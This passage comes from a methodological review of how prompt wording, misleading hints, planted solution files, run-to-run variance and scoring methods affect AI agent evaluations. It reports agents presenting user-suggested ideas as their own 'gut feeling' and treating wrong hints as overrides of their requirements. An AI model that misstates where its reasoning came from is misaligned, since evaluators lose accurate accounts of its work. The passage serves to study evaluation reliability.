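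The only gain was 3 tasks out of 200, for Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro. Wu and colleagues suggest that the advice prompted the model to explore. Run-to-run variation would explain the gain equally well, since the model solved 11 tasks that it had failed without the advice and failed 8 that it had solved.

The same arithmetic helps separate the large drops from the doubtful ones. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 failed about a quarter of the tasks it had solved without advice, and Wu and colleagues attribute such losses entirely to the advice. But it also solved about a third of the tasks it had failed before, and misleading advice can't explain those gains. Much of the change in both directions must be ordinary variation, so its net loss of 6 points is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half of the tasks it had solved without advice and solved only about 7% of those it had failed,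 so its drop from 67.4% to 36.0% is real.

### Different advice for different models

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31, but the comparison is confounded because the models received different advice. Each Gemini model received advice it had generated itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 received advice from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Perhaps models are especially likely to be misled by their own style of mistake, or perhaps Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more misleading advice.

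On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for all the models, and the pattern reversed. The Gemini models lost 7 to 8 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.5 and GPT-5.5 lost 16.5. Wu and colleagues tested Claude and GPT on 200 of the 500 tasks, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable. They judge Claude to be generally the most resistant to bad advice, but it had the smallest loss on only three of the six benchmarks (τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench and MCP-Atlas).

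Claude and GPT can be compared on Terminal-Bench because the same writer produced the advice for both. GPT-5.5 led by 8.6 points without the advice and trailed by 3.7 with it, a 12.3-point change in the gap. The comparison used fewer than a hundred tasks, so some of that change could be due to chance.

### Belief or obedience

An agent that follows a hint may be treating it as an order, or it may believe what the hint claims. One test in *XYEval* helps to separate these explanations. On SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues kept the wrong advice and added an instruction that the agent must follow the user's suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.2% without advice, 68.8% with the advice, and 50.2% with both the advice and the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.0%, 70.8% and 60.6%. The advice alone therefore caused about a third of the combined drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about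 two fifths for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the agents had already been treating "I think" as an order, adding an explicit one would have changed little.

The transcripts support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues used a model to find passages where an agent went along with the advice and to sort them by the reason the agent gave. Most often the agent gave no reason and simply accepted the suggestion as true. These cases made up 54% of the passages for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 67% and 89% for the other models. Appeals to the user's authority made up 10% or less for every model.

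Some agents treated the hint as a command. One concluded that the "user's additional instruction is an *override* of original requirements", and another wrote "I have to follow this instruction, even if I have reservations". The agent let the user's wishes override its other constraints in 24% of the passages from Gemini 3.1 Pro and none from GPT-5.5, so whether a hint is treated as an instruction can depend on the model.

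Agents also presented suggested ideas as their own. In one task, the user suggested changing a function called "stack" in a data library, and the agent later described this as its own "gut feeling". On SWE-bench Verified, the advice more than doubled the rate at which agents claimed the suggested idea as theirs. An evaluator reading such a transcript could easily credit the model with a theory that came from the prompt.

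### How much a warning helps

Wu and colleagues tried two warnings in the system prompt. One told the agent in general terms that users may suggest steps based on false beliefs and that it should evaluate every suggestion critically. The other quoted the wrong advice and told the agent to ignore it.

| Model and benchmark | No advice | Advice | Advice, general warning | Advice, exact warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
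| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench | 67.4 | 36.0 | 55.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Terminal-Bench | 67.4 | 53.9 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ²-bench | 88.8 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 46.8 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 52.3 |

The general warning recovered all of the loss on Terminal-Bench for the newer model and about three fifths of it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro on software bugs, where one file can look as suspicious as another until the agent runs some tests. Knowing that the user might be wrong therefore isn't enough to identify the mistake.

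On the exam questions, both warnings raised the score above what the model achieved without any advice. This makes sense for the exact warning, because it helps to know that a particular line of thought is wrong. The general warning may just have made the model more careful. Wu and colleagues did not test the warnings on unaltered tasks, so a warning could also do harm that these figures don't show, such as making agents distrust a true hint.

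### An answer that agents see and ignore

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often don't use a complete solution they come across. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in the agent's working directory, in a file called solution.sh. gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37%. On a benchmark of everyday digital chores, the tool's help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model saw this in 98% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

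Leaving an answer key alone may be good behavior, so these figures don't simply measure failure, but the agents showed little sign of doing so on principle. A model that read the reasoning after each missed chance found no case where the agent suspected a trap, and few where it preferred to do its own work. In 95% of the missed chances for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent either never mentioned the file or mentioned it and moved on.

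Engländer and colleagues then tested prompts that pushed the agent to explore with increasing force:

| Prompt | Success, original tasks | Success, solution file present | Runs that used the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40.0% | 48.5% | 23.1% |
| + understand the environment first | 41.4% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| + the same, and be curious | 42.4% | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| + the same, and reflect after each command | 42.9% | 53.4% | 30.6% |
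| + the same, and investigate every file found | 44.5% | 55.9% | 37.1% |

(Each of the last three prompts adds its instruction to the request to understand the environment, not to the row above.)

The firmest instruction produced the most exploration and the highest success on the original tasks, where there was no solution to find. Inviting the agent to be curious added almost nothing to the plain request to explore. However, the rows do not form a clean scale from hint to directive, because even the second row is an instruction, and the printed prompt for the reflection row also contains the order to investigate every file. If the agent received that prompt, adding a request to reflect made it less likely to open the solution. Differences of about a point between neighboring rows are also too small to rank the wordings with confidence, given that they come from one model and 80 tasks.

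The request to explore also raised scores on the other two benchmarks, by 2 points on the digital chores and 4 on software bugs. A harness that includes such a line by default therefore gives its model a small advantage that a table of scores won't show.

A well-timed reminder had more effect than general curiosity. When the agent first saw the file, the harness asked it whether anything it had observed could be relevant, which raised the share of runs that used the file from 37% to 53%. Telling the agent at the start to find the file and run it raised the share to 95%. Because the reminder left the choice to the agent, the 42-point gap is the clearest measure here of what a directive adds. Some of that gap comes from content, since only the directive named the file.

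### Wording, ease of acting, or place in the prompt

Wording partly explains why a model would neglect a finished solution and trust a bad guess. Adding "do not redo it" to a displayed fact reduced repeated steps, and an order to follow bad advice made the advice far more harmful. But imperative wording isn't enough by itself. When Engländer and colleagues named the solution file SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST on software tasks, agents used it in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% when the name was just SOLUTION.

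A second explanation is that agents act on whatever gives them an obvious next move. "Update sshd_config" gives them one, but an agent that reads a checklist entry marked DONE has to connect it with the request and work out what follows. This would fit the error-detection test, where the GPT and Claude models matched a stated number of errors by lengthening or shortening a list, and the reservation test, where older agents ignored a count that meant they should search again. It can't be the whole explanation, because the hints on Humanity's Last Exam suggested a line of thought rather than an action and still lowered every model's score by between 3 and 7 points.

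The most direct evidence concerns where the words appear, because Zhang and colleagues and Engländer and colleagues both tested the same content in different places. When the directives in the procurement test went into the system prompt instead of the user's message, Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects fell from 84% to 39%. When the text of a Terminal-Bench solution went into the task prompt, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 76% of tasks, compared with 56% when the solution was in a file. Models seem to give the most weight to the user's current request, which gives bad advice in that request an advantage over a help page or a tool result. The tests of the system prompt covered only two Qwen models, though, and other developers may train their models to give standing instructions more weight.

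The experiments' design may therefore explain much of the apparent contradiction. Agents followed suggestions from the user but neglected facts that mostly came from the environment or an attached record. No single experiment here gave an agent the same content as a fact, a suggestion and an order from each of those sources.

### What carries over to a true count

A count of remaining items differs from the hints in all of these experiments. The advice in *XYEval* was always wrong, and it named a place to look or a method to use. A count such as "2 remain" names neither, so it can't send an agent to the wrong file. The *XYEval* results also provide little evidence about stopping, because agents given the advice searched in different places but took about as many turns as agents without it.

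*XYEval* does not show how much a true hint helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6% when Wu and colleagues restated the bug reports with the reporters' own theories included, and 68.8% when they replaced those theories with wrong advice. They did not test the reports without any theory, so the 7.8-point difference could reflect the harm of bad advice, the benefit of good advice, or both.

In the procurement test, the displayed fact was usually a reason to hold back, whereas a count of remaining items is a reason to go on. PM-Bench is a better guide to the effect of counts, and in that test the record by itself did not make agents look further. If counts work the same way, "2 remain" would do little to keep an agent searching once it has run out of obvious places to look. "Find the remaining 2" would keep it searching, perhaps long after the search had stopped being worthwhile.

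## How large wording effects are beside ordinary variation between runs

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. If repeating a test can move the score by ten points, a ten-point gain after adding a sentence may be due to chance. An evaluator therefore has to compare the effect of a prompt change with the spread of scores across repeated runs.

### Splitting the spread in two

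Wiedmann and colleagues measured that spread in detail, recording 18,240 runs. Their agents had to find a published scientific model on the computer and operate it correctly, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies (a measure of their distance) from images. In the main experiment, they varied five things: how much the prompt revealed about the scientific model, whether the agent reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how many minutes it had, and which of three Qwen3.5 models it used. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. On the three tasks where the scientific model was worth using, a run's score was the share of the gap it closed between the Qwen model's unaided result and the scientific model's result.

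They then split the variance of these scores (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts. σ²<sub>between</sub> measures how far apart the configurations' averages lie, and σ²<sub>within</sub> measures how far single runs fall from the average of their own configuration. Averages of five runs would differ a little by luck even if every configuration were equally good, so the calculation subtracts that part from σ²<sub>between</sub>. The share of the variance due to the configuration is

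σ²<sub>between</sub> / (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub>)

This share was 46% among runs that submitted an answer clearly better than a trivial one, and repetition accounted for the other 54%. Among all runs that submitted an answer, repetition accounted for 61%.

Prompts can still matter when they explain no more of the variance than repetition does. Suppose two prompts average 50 and 70 points, and single runs typically land 10 points from their prompt's average. Each average is also 10 points from the overall mean, so prompt and repetition each explain half of the variance. A single run of each prompt could put them in the wrong order. But after 20 runs of each, the uncertainty in the gap is only about 3 points, and the second prompt is clearly better. Repeating runs averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a 20-point confound caused by the prompt.

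The 54% also depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. If they had compared only paraphrases of one prompt, the configurations would presumably have differed less, and repetition would have explained a larger share of the variance.

### Facts, instructions and model size

Wiedmann and colleagues measured each factor's effect as the gap between its best and worst average, divided by the typical spread of repeated runs:

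| What they varied | Classifying DNA | Galaxy redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model size | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Time limit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Instruction to check the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Information in the prompt had the largest effect on every task, ahead of model size. It also made runs cheaper and shorter. The levels of information ranged from no help to a complete recipe for the task, with the specialist's name and loading instructions in between. On the galaxy task, the average score was about the same at every level below the recipe. With the recipe, every run that finished matched the specialist's score. The table shows that facts in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model, but it doesn't measure the effect of giving only a total, which is much less help than a recipe.

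The instruction to check the answer is closer to a change of wording. Its strongest version told agents not to submit unless their own checks were convincing. The best and worst averages among its four versions differed by about a tenth of the run-to-run spread, roughly what chance would produce with several hundred runs per version. In further tests with two models, agents checked their answers against reference data in 19% of runs without the instruction and 22% with the strongest version. Giving them a tool that scored their answer roughly tripled that share, although part of the increase came from calls to the tool itself.

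How much the information helped also depended on the model. After allowing for the other factors, the interaction between model and information accounted for 13% of the variance on the RNA task and 4% on the DNA task. Wiedmann and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 separately. On all three tasks, its results depended most on the time limit and second most on the information.

More runs can also finish while the average score of finished runs falls. This happened when the smallest model had 20 minutes instead of 5, partly because weak runs that would have timed out now counted. If stating the total leads struggling agents to carry on until they have something to submit, it could likewise lower the average among finished runs without making any run worse.

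### More work for the same success

A prompt can change how hard an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before seeing any results. In the main benchmark's 4,644 valid runs, agents made small code repairs, which hidden tests then checked. Most versions of the prompt kept the task, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word and added one instruction.

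| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens, compared with the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 2.4–7.4 times |
| Think very deeply and verify every step | 1.6–2.2 times |
| Be absolutely certain before finishing | 1.3–1.9 times |
| The same requirements restated at length | about the same |
| Make the smallest sufficient change, stop when the tests pass | 0.5–1.2 times |

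(Each range covers the open-weight models that received that instruction.)

Restating the requirements made the prompt longer without asking for anything new and had no effect, so length doesn't explain the other rows. Agents told to develop several approaches typically considered three or four more than usual and discarded all but one. They succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 96.5% for the plain prompt. With success already so high, the experiment could detect only changes of about 2.8 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

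The apparent benefit of asking for several approaches came mainly from a few unlucky runs of the plain prompt. Asking for several approaches raised success from 80.5% to 85.3% on combinations of task and model that Weinberger and Hozez had classed as hard because the plain prompt did badly on them in the same data. When they used one set of runs to pick the hard combinations and another to test them, the plain prompt succeeded 98.3% of the time and the benefit shrank to 0.4 points.

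The extra effort was more than ordinary variation between runs. The cost of repeated runs under one prompt typically varied by 12–23%, far less than the larger effects in the table. In a follow-up on three models, Weinberger and Hozez reworded each of the first three instructions in four ways. Every version increased reasoning on every model, but the size of the increase depended on the wording. A concise request for several approaches tripled reasoning, while a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7.

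The harness affected cost even more. On matching tasks, the same models cost 5 to 30 times as much per success in Claude Code as in a lighter harness called PI.DEV, at similar success rates. If models are run in different harnesses, a ranking by cost could therefore easily reflect differences between the harnesses rather than the models.

Saving effort can also lead to failures. The instruction to make the smallest change and stop when the tests passed did no harm on well-specified tasks. On one task with an ambiguous description, agents given the instruction failed the hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs, compared with none of 5 under the plain prompt, because they never opened the file that listed the requirements. Five runs are too few to establish that the instruction caused the failures, but skipping that file is the kind of premature stopping one would expect from a stopping rule.

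Harder coding tasks also show a change in effort without a clear change in success. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) rewrote the descriptions of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as three messages each, sent one after another in a single conversation. Four models did every task three times in each form. Splitting the prompt roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeats. Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests, so these results don't rule out a modest effect. They also mention earlier tests on short programming problems in which splitting the prompt did change performance.

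The rewritten messages didn't mention the splitting, so the agents presumably didn't know how many more were coming. The experiment had no condition that disclosed a total, for example by telling agents "this is part 1 of 3".

Changes in effort are easier to detect than changes in success. The effort in a run can double or halve, but its result is only a pass or a fail, and when nearly all runs pass, the success rate has little room to rise. A finding that success did not change is therefore usually weaker than a finding that effort doubled.

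### Rewording the same request

An ideal agent would respond the same way to a paraphrase, which is meant to leave the information in a prompt unchanged, but should sometimes behave differently when told a total, which adds information. Studies of paraphrases therefore measure sensitivity to phrasing, not the effect of stating a total. A model could respond strongly to a total but not to phrasing, which would be a good sign. Paraphrase studies do show how far scores can move when nothing relevant has changed. If adding "there are 5 objects" moves a score by no more than that, the number itself may not be responsible.

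Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed agents in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. Most prompts, such as "Do what you want," gave the agents no particular job. The agents could read and write files, run code or finish, and had up to 50 turns.

To test the effect of wording, Kozachek and Srivastava gave two small models four rewordings of these open prompts in four settings, with ten runs for each combination. Each model produced the same kind of output under every rewording. The files that Llama-3.1-8B wrote were always boilerplate, such as a nearly empty "new file", and never contradicted the records. Qwen2.5-7B wrote no boilerplate, and the few files it produced agreed with the records.

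The rates were much less stable. Given school course records and told "Do what you want", Qwen wrote in its reasoning in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs under one rewording and in every run under another. In a separate test in a folder without such records, the number of turns one model spent probing the limits of its environment fell from about three per run to almost none.

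Some of these swings could be ordinary variation between runs. In the city-budget setting, Llama produced something (a file or a task of its own) in 53% of runs under "Do what you want", and in 100% and 80% under the two rewordings. When Kozachek and Srivastava later reran the original prompt with the same 15 seeds, Llama's rate was 100%, so repeating the prompt raised the rate as much as the first rewording had.

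A rise from 8 of 15 runs to all 15 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, although it is less surprising given that it was one of the largest changes among ten models. Something may have changed between the two dates, perhaps how the provider ran the model. If so, an evaluator who tests one prompt in spring and another in autumn could mistake that change for an effect of wording.

One comparison within the rewording test does point to a real effect. "No task has been assigned to you" and "There is currently no task for you to complete" mean nearly the same thing, but across the four settings, Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs after the first sentence and 32 of 40 after the second. The count was higher after the second sentence in every setting, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

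Changes to the prompt's content had more uniform effects in the same folders. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the share of runs that produced something rose from 19% to 86% across ten models. The share that read the records fell from 97% to 50%, so the agents often summarized files they hadn't opened. But one added pointer, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", left the agents behaving almost as they did under the open prompts.

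### Changes along the way

An agent can also take different steps without its success rate changing. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared what agents did when given a question and when given edited versions of it. The study used ten models, two ways of prompting an agent to work in steps, and three sets of questions: school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and questions that require facts from several documents. Two kinds of edit changed the wording, by paraphrasing the question or substituting synonyms. Three others changed the order, changed the layout, or added an irrelevant sentence. None of the edits was meant to change the correct answer.

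When Zhang and Guo compared edits of similar size, changes in wording altered the agent's final answer more often than changes in presentation, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Wording changes had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, question set and prompting method. For models outside the Qwen family, the gap was 11.1 points.

This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Zhang and Guo reserved a further model, Qwen2.5-14B, to check where the gap would appear. The gap averaged only 1.1 points in the four combinations where they expected a clear one. They also had a second model judge a sample of the decisions about whether an answer had changed. It agreed only moderately with the first judge, and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations when they used its judgments. They don't report how often answers change when an agent gets the same question twice.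 This ordinary variation should affect both groups of edits, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but without that figure we can't tell how many of the changed answers are due to the edits.

In the step-by-step records of Qwen2.5-14B, the agent's first action tended to be the same under both groups of edits. From the second step on, its written reasoning differed more from the original after a change of wording than after a change of presentation, by 6 to 10 points on a similarity scale.

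Zhang and Guo note that an agent can keep a correct answer while taking a very different path, but they don't separately report how much the path changed when the answer stayed the same. Their measure of how many later steps an edit disturbed covers only runs in which the answer changed. Across the original ten models, changes of wording disturbed more steps in arithmetic, made no difference in competition mathematics, and disturbed slightly fewer in the document questions, though that last difference could be chance. In the coding experiments, agents developed and discarded extra solutions but passed the tests about as often, which is better evidence that agents can work differently and still reach the same result.

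### When the scoring method creates the effect

Disagreement between scoring methods is central to the sceptical view of prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that unstable scoring caused much of what researchers had blamed on unstable models. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks under 12 differently worded prompts. They compared the usual automatic scoring with the verdicts of another language model, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

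On multiple-choice questions, the automatic method scores the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, not a written reply. That option can depend on details such as whether the prompt labels the options with letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across prompts. When a model judged the replies instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

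The ranking of models also became steadier. In the table, a correlation of 1 means every prompt ranks the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Correlation of rankings, automatic scoring | Correlation of rankings, model as judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
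| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

(The correlations cover four open models in the first three rows and all seven in the last. The final column comes from people who marked one model's answers to 50 questions in each row.)

The MATH row shows that a program can score as steadily as a judge if it recognizes equivalent answers. But wording can still have an effect when scoring is better. The ranking of the four models on GPQA remained unstable even with a judge, perhaps because the models were close together. And human markers, who had no trouble with unusual phrasing, found that on about half of the GPQA questions the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. The models always took their most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain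 those reversals. Average accuracy can stay almost the same because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

Hua and colleagues did not test agents. A grader that checks whether a database holds the right reservation won't mark a success as a failure because the agent described it oddly. If the prompt's wording changes scores under such a grader, it has normally changed what happened.

Format can still interfere earlier, when the harness translates a model's text into actions. Kozachek and Srivastava found that 55% of Gemma-3-12B's turns in the folder without records were text that the harness couldn't read as an action, while the model made almost no such errors in the folders with records. Weinberger and Hozez found that a translation program they had placed between the harness and the models silently removed every tool description under its default settings, and all six models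 failed. A grader that checks the final state would record these as failures to do the task, and rereading the agents' answers wouldn't reveal the cause. The empty answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave when it saw a running count were a similar problem.

Some evidence from agents supports the sceptics' conclusion about averages. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated business software, six agents did the same 555 tasks three times with GPT-6 Luna playing the user and three times with Claude Haiku 5.5. The two models presumably phrased their messages differently, and may also have revealed details at different points. Changing the user moved an agent's average success by at most 2 points, but it changed 7% to 14% of individual verdicts.

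Most of those changed verdicts probably came from ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.5, 9.1% of verdicts differed between the two users, but 7.2% and 7.9% differed between repeats with the same user. Changing the user therefore accounts for perhaps one or two percentage points. An evaluator who compared single runs might have attributed the full 9.1% to the user's wording.

Disclosing a fact can have a much larger effect than this. Telling the newest models how many records matched in the reservation test stopped them from acting without asking, and the scoring can't have caused that, because an agent either took the action or didn't. The budget text that erased Llama-3.1-8B's lead over Qwen2.5-7B had a far smaller effect, so repeating that test mattered more.

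## Cases and audits from evaluations already run

Most evaluators test only one wording of their prompt, so they can't tell how that wording affected the scores. In a few ordinary evaluations, people noticed the effect anyway, usually because someone kept unusually detailed logs or repeated the test. None of these evaluations compared a prompt that stated the total with one that didn't, so they apply to totals only by analogy.

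### A text adventure with a hidden scorecard

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place and types short commands such as "open dresser". The player has to discover what the world contains, so these games are well suited to testing exploration. In 2025, Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* compared 17 models on four such games.

The blog's author wrote a list of achievements for the early part of each game, such as answering the phone or unlocking the car. A program awarded an achievement when the game printed a certain phrase, and it stopped the run after a fixed number of turns (40 in a game called 9:05). The models weren't told about the achievements. The prompt template in a companion post, Entropic Thoughts' *Getting an LLM to Play Text Adventures*, doesn't mention a turn limit or a score either. So as far as the published material shows, the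 agents had no total, progress count or budget counter.

A player who knows that only 40 turns remain should spend few of them examining objects, while a player who expects to finish the whole game has good reason to examine more. The author noticed that stronger models examine more objects, and considered not counting those turns to avoid penalizing them. The author decided to count them after all, reasoning that examining objects is probably part of how stronger models get further. That may be right, but the scores still partly measure how well each model's usual pace suited a turn limit it didn't know about.

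### Tuning the prompt on one contestant

The author had developed the prompt by watching Claude 4 Sonnet play 9:05. Developing a prompt this way can unintentionally favor the model being watched. Each time the evaluator sees that model fail, they change the prompt until the failure goes away, so the final prompt addresses that model's mistakes. A model that makes different mistakes gets instructions it doesn't need and none that address its own.

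Claude 4 Sonnet did come out level with the best after four games. The author then tried five of the leading models on three more games, and Sonnet's advantage mostly disappeared. The author suggests that this was to be expected, since the new games diluted the one used for tuning. These are the plain averages:

| Model | First four games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 19% |
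| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 45% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 44% | 26% |

The order almost exactly reverses. The details don't fit a tuned prompt well, even though the reversal looks like strong evidence of one. Sonnet scored 80% on 9:05, where tuning should have helped most. Both Gemini models also scored 80%, and Grok 4 scored 86%. Sonnet's lead came from two games that the author hadn't used for tuning.

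Chance is a simpler explanation. Each figure comes from one run per game, because a session with the most expensive model cost about four dollars. When the author later ran Gemini 2.5 Flash six times on each game, the standard deviation ranged from 3 points on one game to 32 on another, where its scores ran from 0% to 71%. If the other models vary as much, a four-game average is uncertain by about 5 points and an average over the three new games by about 11. Every gap between two models in the table could then be due to chance, so this evaluation can't show whether the prompt favored Sonnet, though it may well have.

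All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but one of the author's remarks is still relevant. The expensive models hardly outperformed cheaper ones from the same families, and the author wondered whether the detailed prompt was the reason, because a stronger model may need less guidance. If so, the prompt narrowed the gap between models by helping the weaker ones more. That would be a model-by-prompt interaction, even though every model received the same prompt.

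### Questions helped more than hints

The guidance required the model to answer questions before each command about its main goal, its smaller goals, the puzzles it hadn't solved and what it had already tried. The model also had to keep a log of its last 20 actions. An earlier version of the prompt had let it decide what to write down, and it forgot most of what mattered. One weaker model kept circling a bathroom looking for a safe place to put a gold watch, and gradually came to treat this search as the main objective of the game. The log prevented many loops like this.

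Hints did much less. The author would stop a run, write a useful thought into the model's notes as if it were the model's own, and start the game again. The model might try the idea once or twice before returning to whatever it had been stuck on. The author measured neither effect, so this is the author's impression from watching many games.

An agent can ignore a note, but a question makes it produce an answer at every turn. That fits the procurement experiment, in which agents often overlooked an accurate record of finished work. If agents also overlook progress counts, asking "how many of the 5 objects have you found?" might have more effect than displaying "3 of 5". The risk of asking is that agents often report their own progress incorrectly.

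### What two larger benchmarks tell the agent

Two research benchmarks use the same kind of game, and both papers print their system prompts. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 25 adventures from the company Infocom, mostly published in the 1980s. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) includes 122 games, from short synthetic household chores to long adventures written for people.

| | Text-adventure blog | TextQuests | TALES |
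|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score in the prompt | no | yes | no |
| Current score in the prompt | no | no | no |
| Moves left in the prompt | no | no | no |
| Cap on a run | fixed for each game | 500 steps | 100 steps |
| What the evaluator counts | hidden achievements | hidden checkpoints | the game's own points |

(The current score can still reach an agent through the game's own text. Cui and colleagues note that most of their games give the player a score during play, though some give one only at the end.)

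The TextQuests prompt gives agents a total, in a line reading "MAX SCORE" followed by a number, but the benchmark doesn't grade on that score. Phan and colleagues instead count how many essential checkpoints an agent passes, because Infocom's designers often awarded points for exploring rather than for advancing the story. In two of the games, a player can reach the end with a score far below the maximum. An agent that tries to reach the stated maximum might therefore use its steps to collect points that don't count toward its grade. The line might also help an agent, since a score far below the maximum suggests that much of the game remains. Phan and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the line, so its effect is unknown.

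In TALES, the agent reads that its goal is to finish the game "with the highest score", but not that the run will end after 100 steps. Following a perfect walkthrough for 100 steps would earn only 57% of the points in the human-written games, some of which take more than 500 steps to complete. An agent that knew this could go for the nearest points and forget about the ending. Cui and colleagues kept the prompt short on purpose, to see what models do without expert guidance. That is a reasonable aim, though it means that the scores describe agents that are playing a longer game than the one the evaluators grade. (The best agents scored under 15% on these games, so the cap wasn't what held them back.)

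TextQuests also tests, by accident, how extra information changes a ranking. Every model played once with no help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its context. The booklets answer questions about each puzzle in stages, often cryptically, rather than giving a walkthrough.

| Model | Progress without booklets | Progress with booklets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% |
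| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% |

Grok 3 mini leads GPT-5 mini by 6.5 points without the booklets and trails it by 9.9 with them, a swing of 16.4 points. Each score is an average over 25 games, so luck in a single game has little effect, though Phan and colleagues don't report how much scores would vary across repeated runs. Scores without the booklets measure puzzle-solving with little help, and scores with them also measure how well a model uses a long document, so neither set is the correct one.

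The booklets clearly helped, but the blog's hints hardly did. The booklets covered the whole game and were in the prompt from the start, while the blog's author inserted single thoughts into notes that the model rewrote every turn. The models were also different, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered.

### One example address

In the 2026 report *I Put One Example in a Prompt*, a developer describes a coding agent that read a whole project without opening its documentation. The developer wanted to know whether AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents, makes the agents cheaper to run. In one condition, the agent had no copy of the project and could read it only by requesting web addresses from a small server.

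Over ten runs, the server logged 70 requests, 39 for lists of files and 31 for source code. The agent never opened a markdown file, the format of AGENTS.md and the other documents. According to the prompt, addresses ending in a slash return a list of files, and the example given was the address of "src", the source code folder. The agent started there. When the same agent worked on a local copy with ordinary tools, it looked for AGENTS.md first.

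The developer blames the example, but the local agent had different tools as well as a different prompt, and according to the report this wasn't a controlled study. The ten runs show that the behavior was stable under that prompt, but more runs of the same setup wouldn't show what caused it. That would take a run on the same server without the example, or with an example that points to the top folder. It's also unclear how the example would have affected the agent. The agent may have taken it as a recommended method, or it may have started in a folder whose list of files didn't include the documents and never gone back up.

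A case from the text adventures comes closer to showing a cause. The first version of the prompt used "ENTER DOOR" to illustrate how the model should write its command. The models then brought up doors unnecessarily, typing commands about entering the southern door to the bathroom where "go south" would do. One model's reasoning included the line "the prompt asks me to enter a door". Entropic Thoughts removed the example, and the behavior stopped. Removing the example was a much better test of the cause than more runs with it in place would have been, and the result agrees with the model's stated reasoning.

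Together, the two reports make it very likely that an example can act as an instruction. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody writes up the examples that had no effect. The number of examples could also act as an instruction. If a prompt shows the desired format for a report with three sample entries, an agent might stop at three even though the prompt states no total.

The coding agent answered correctly in every run, so its success rate gave no sign that anything was wrong. The developer had kept the server's log for an unrelated reason, and admits that without it they would have concluded that agents ignore documentation when reading a project remotely. A change of strategy like this one affects the score only when it hinders the agent, for example by using up its time.

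### When a time limit turns effort into failure

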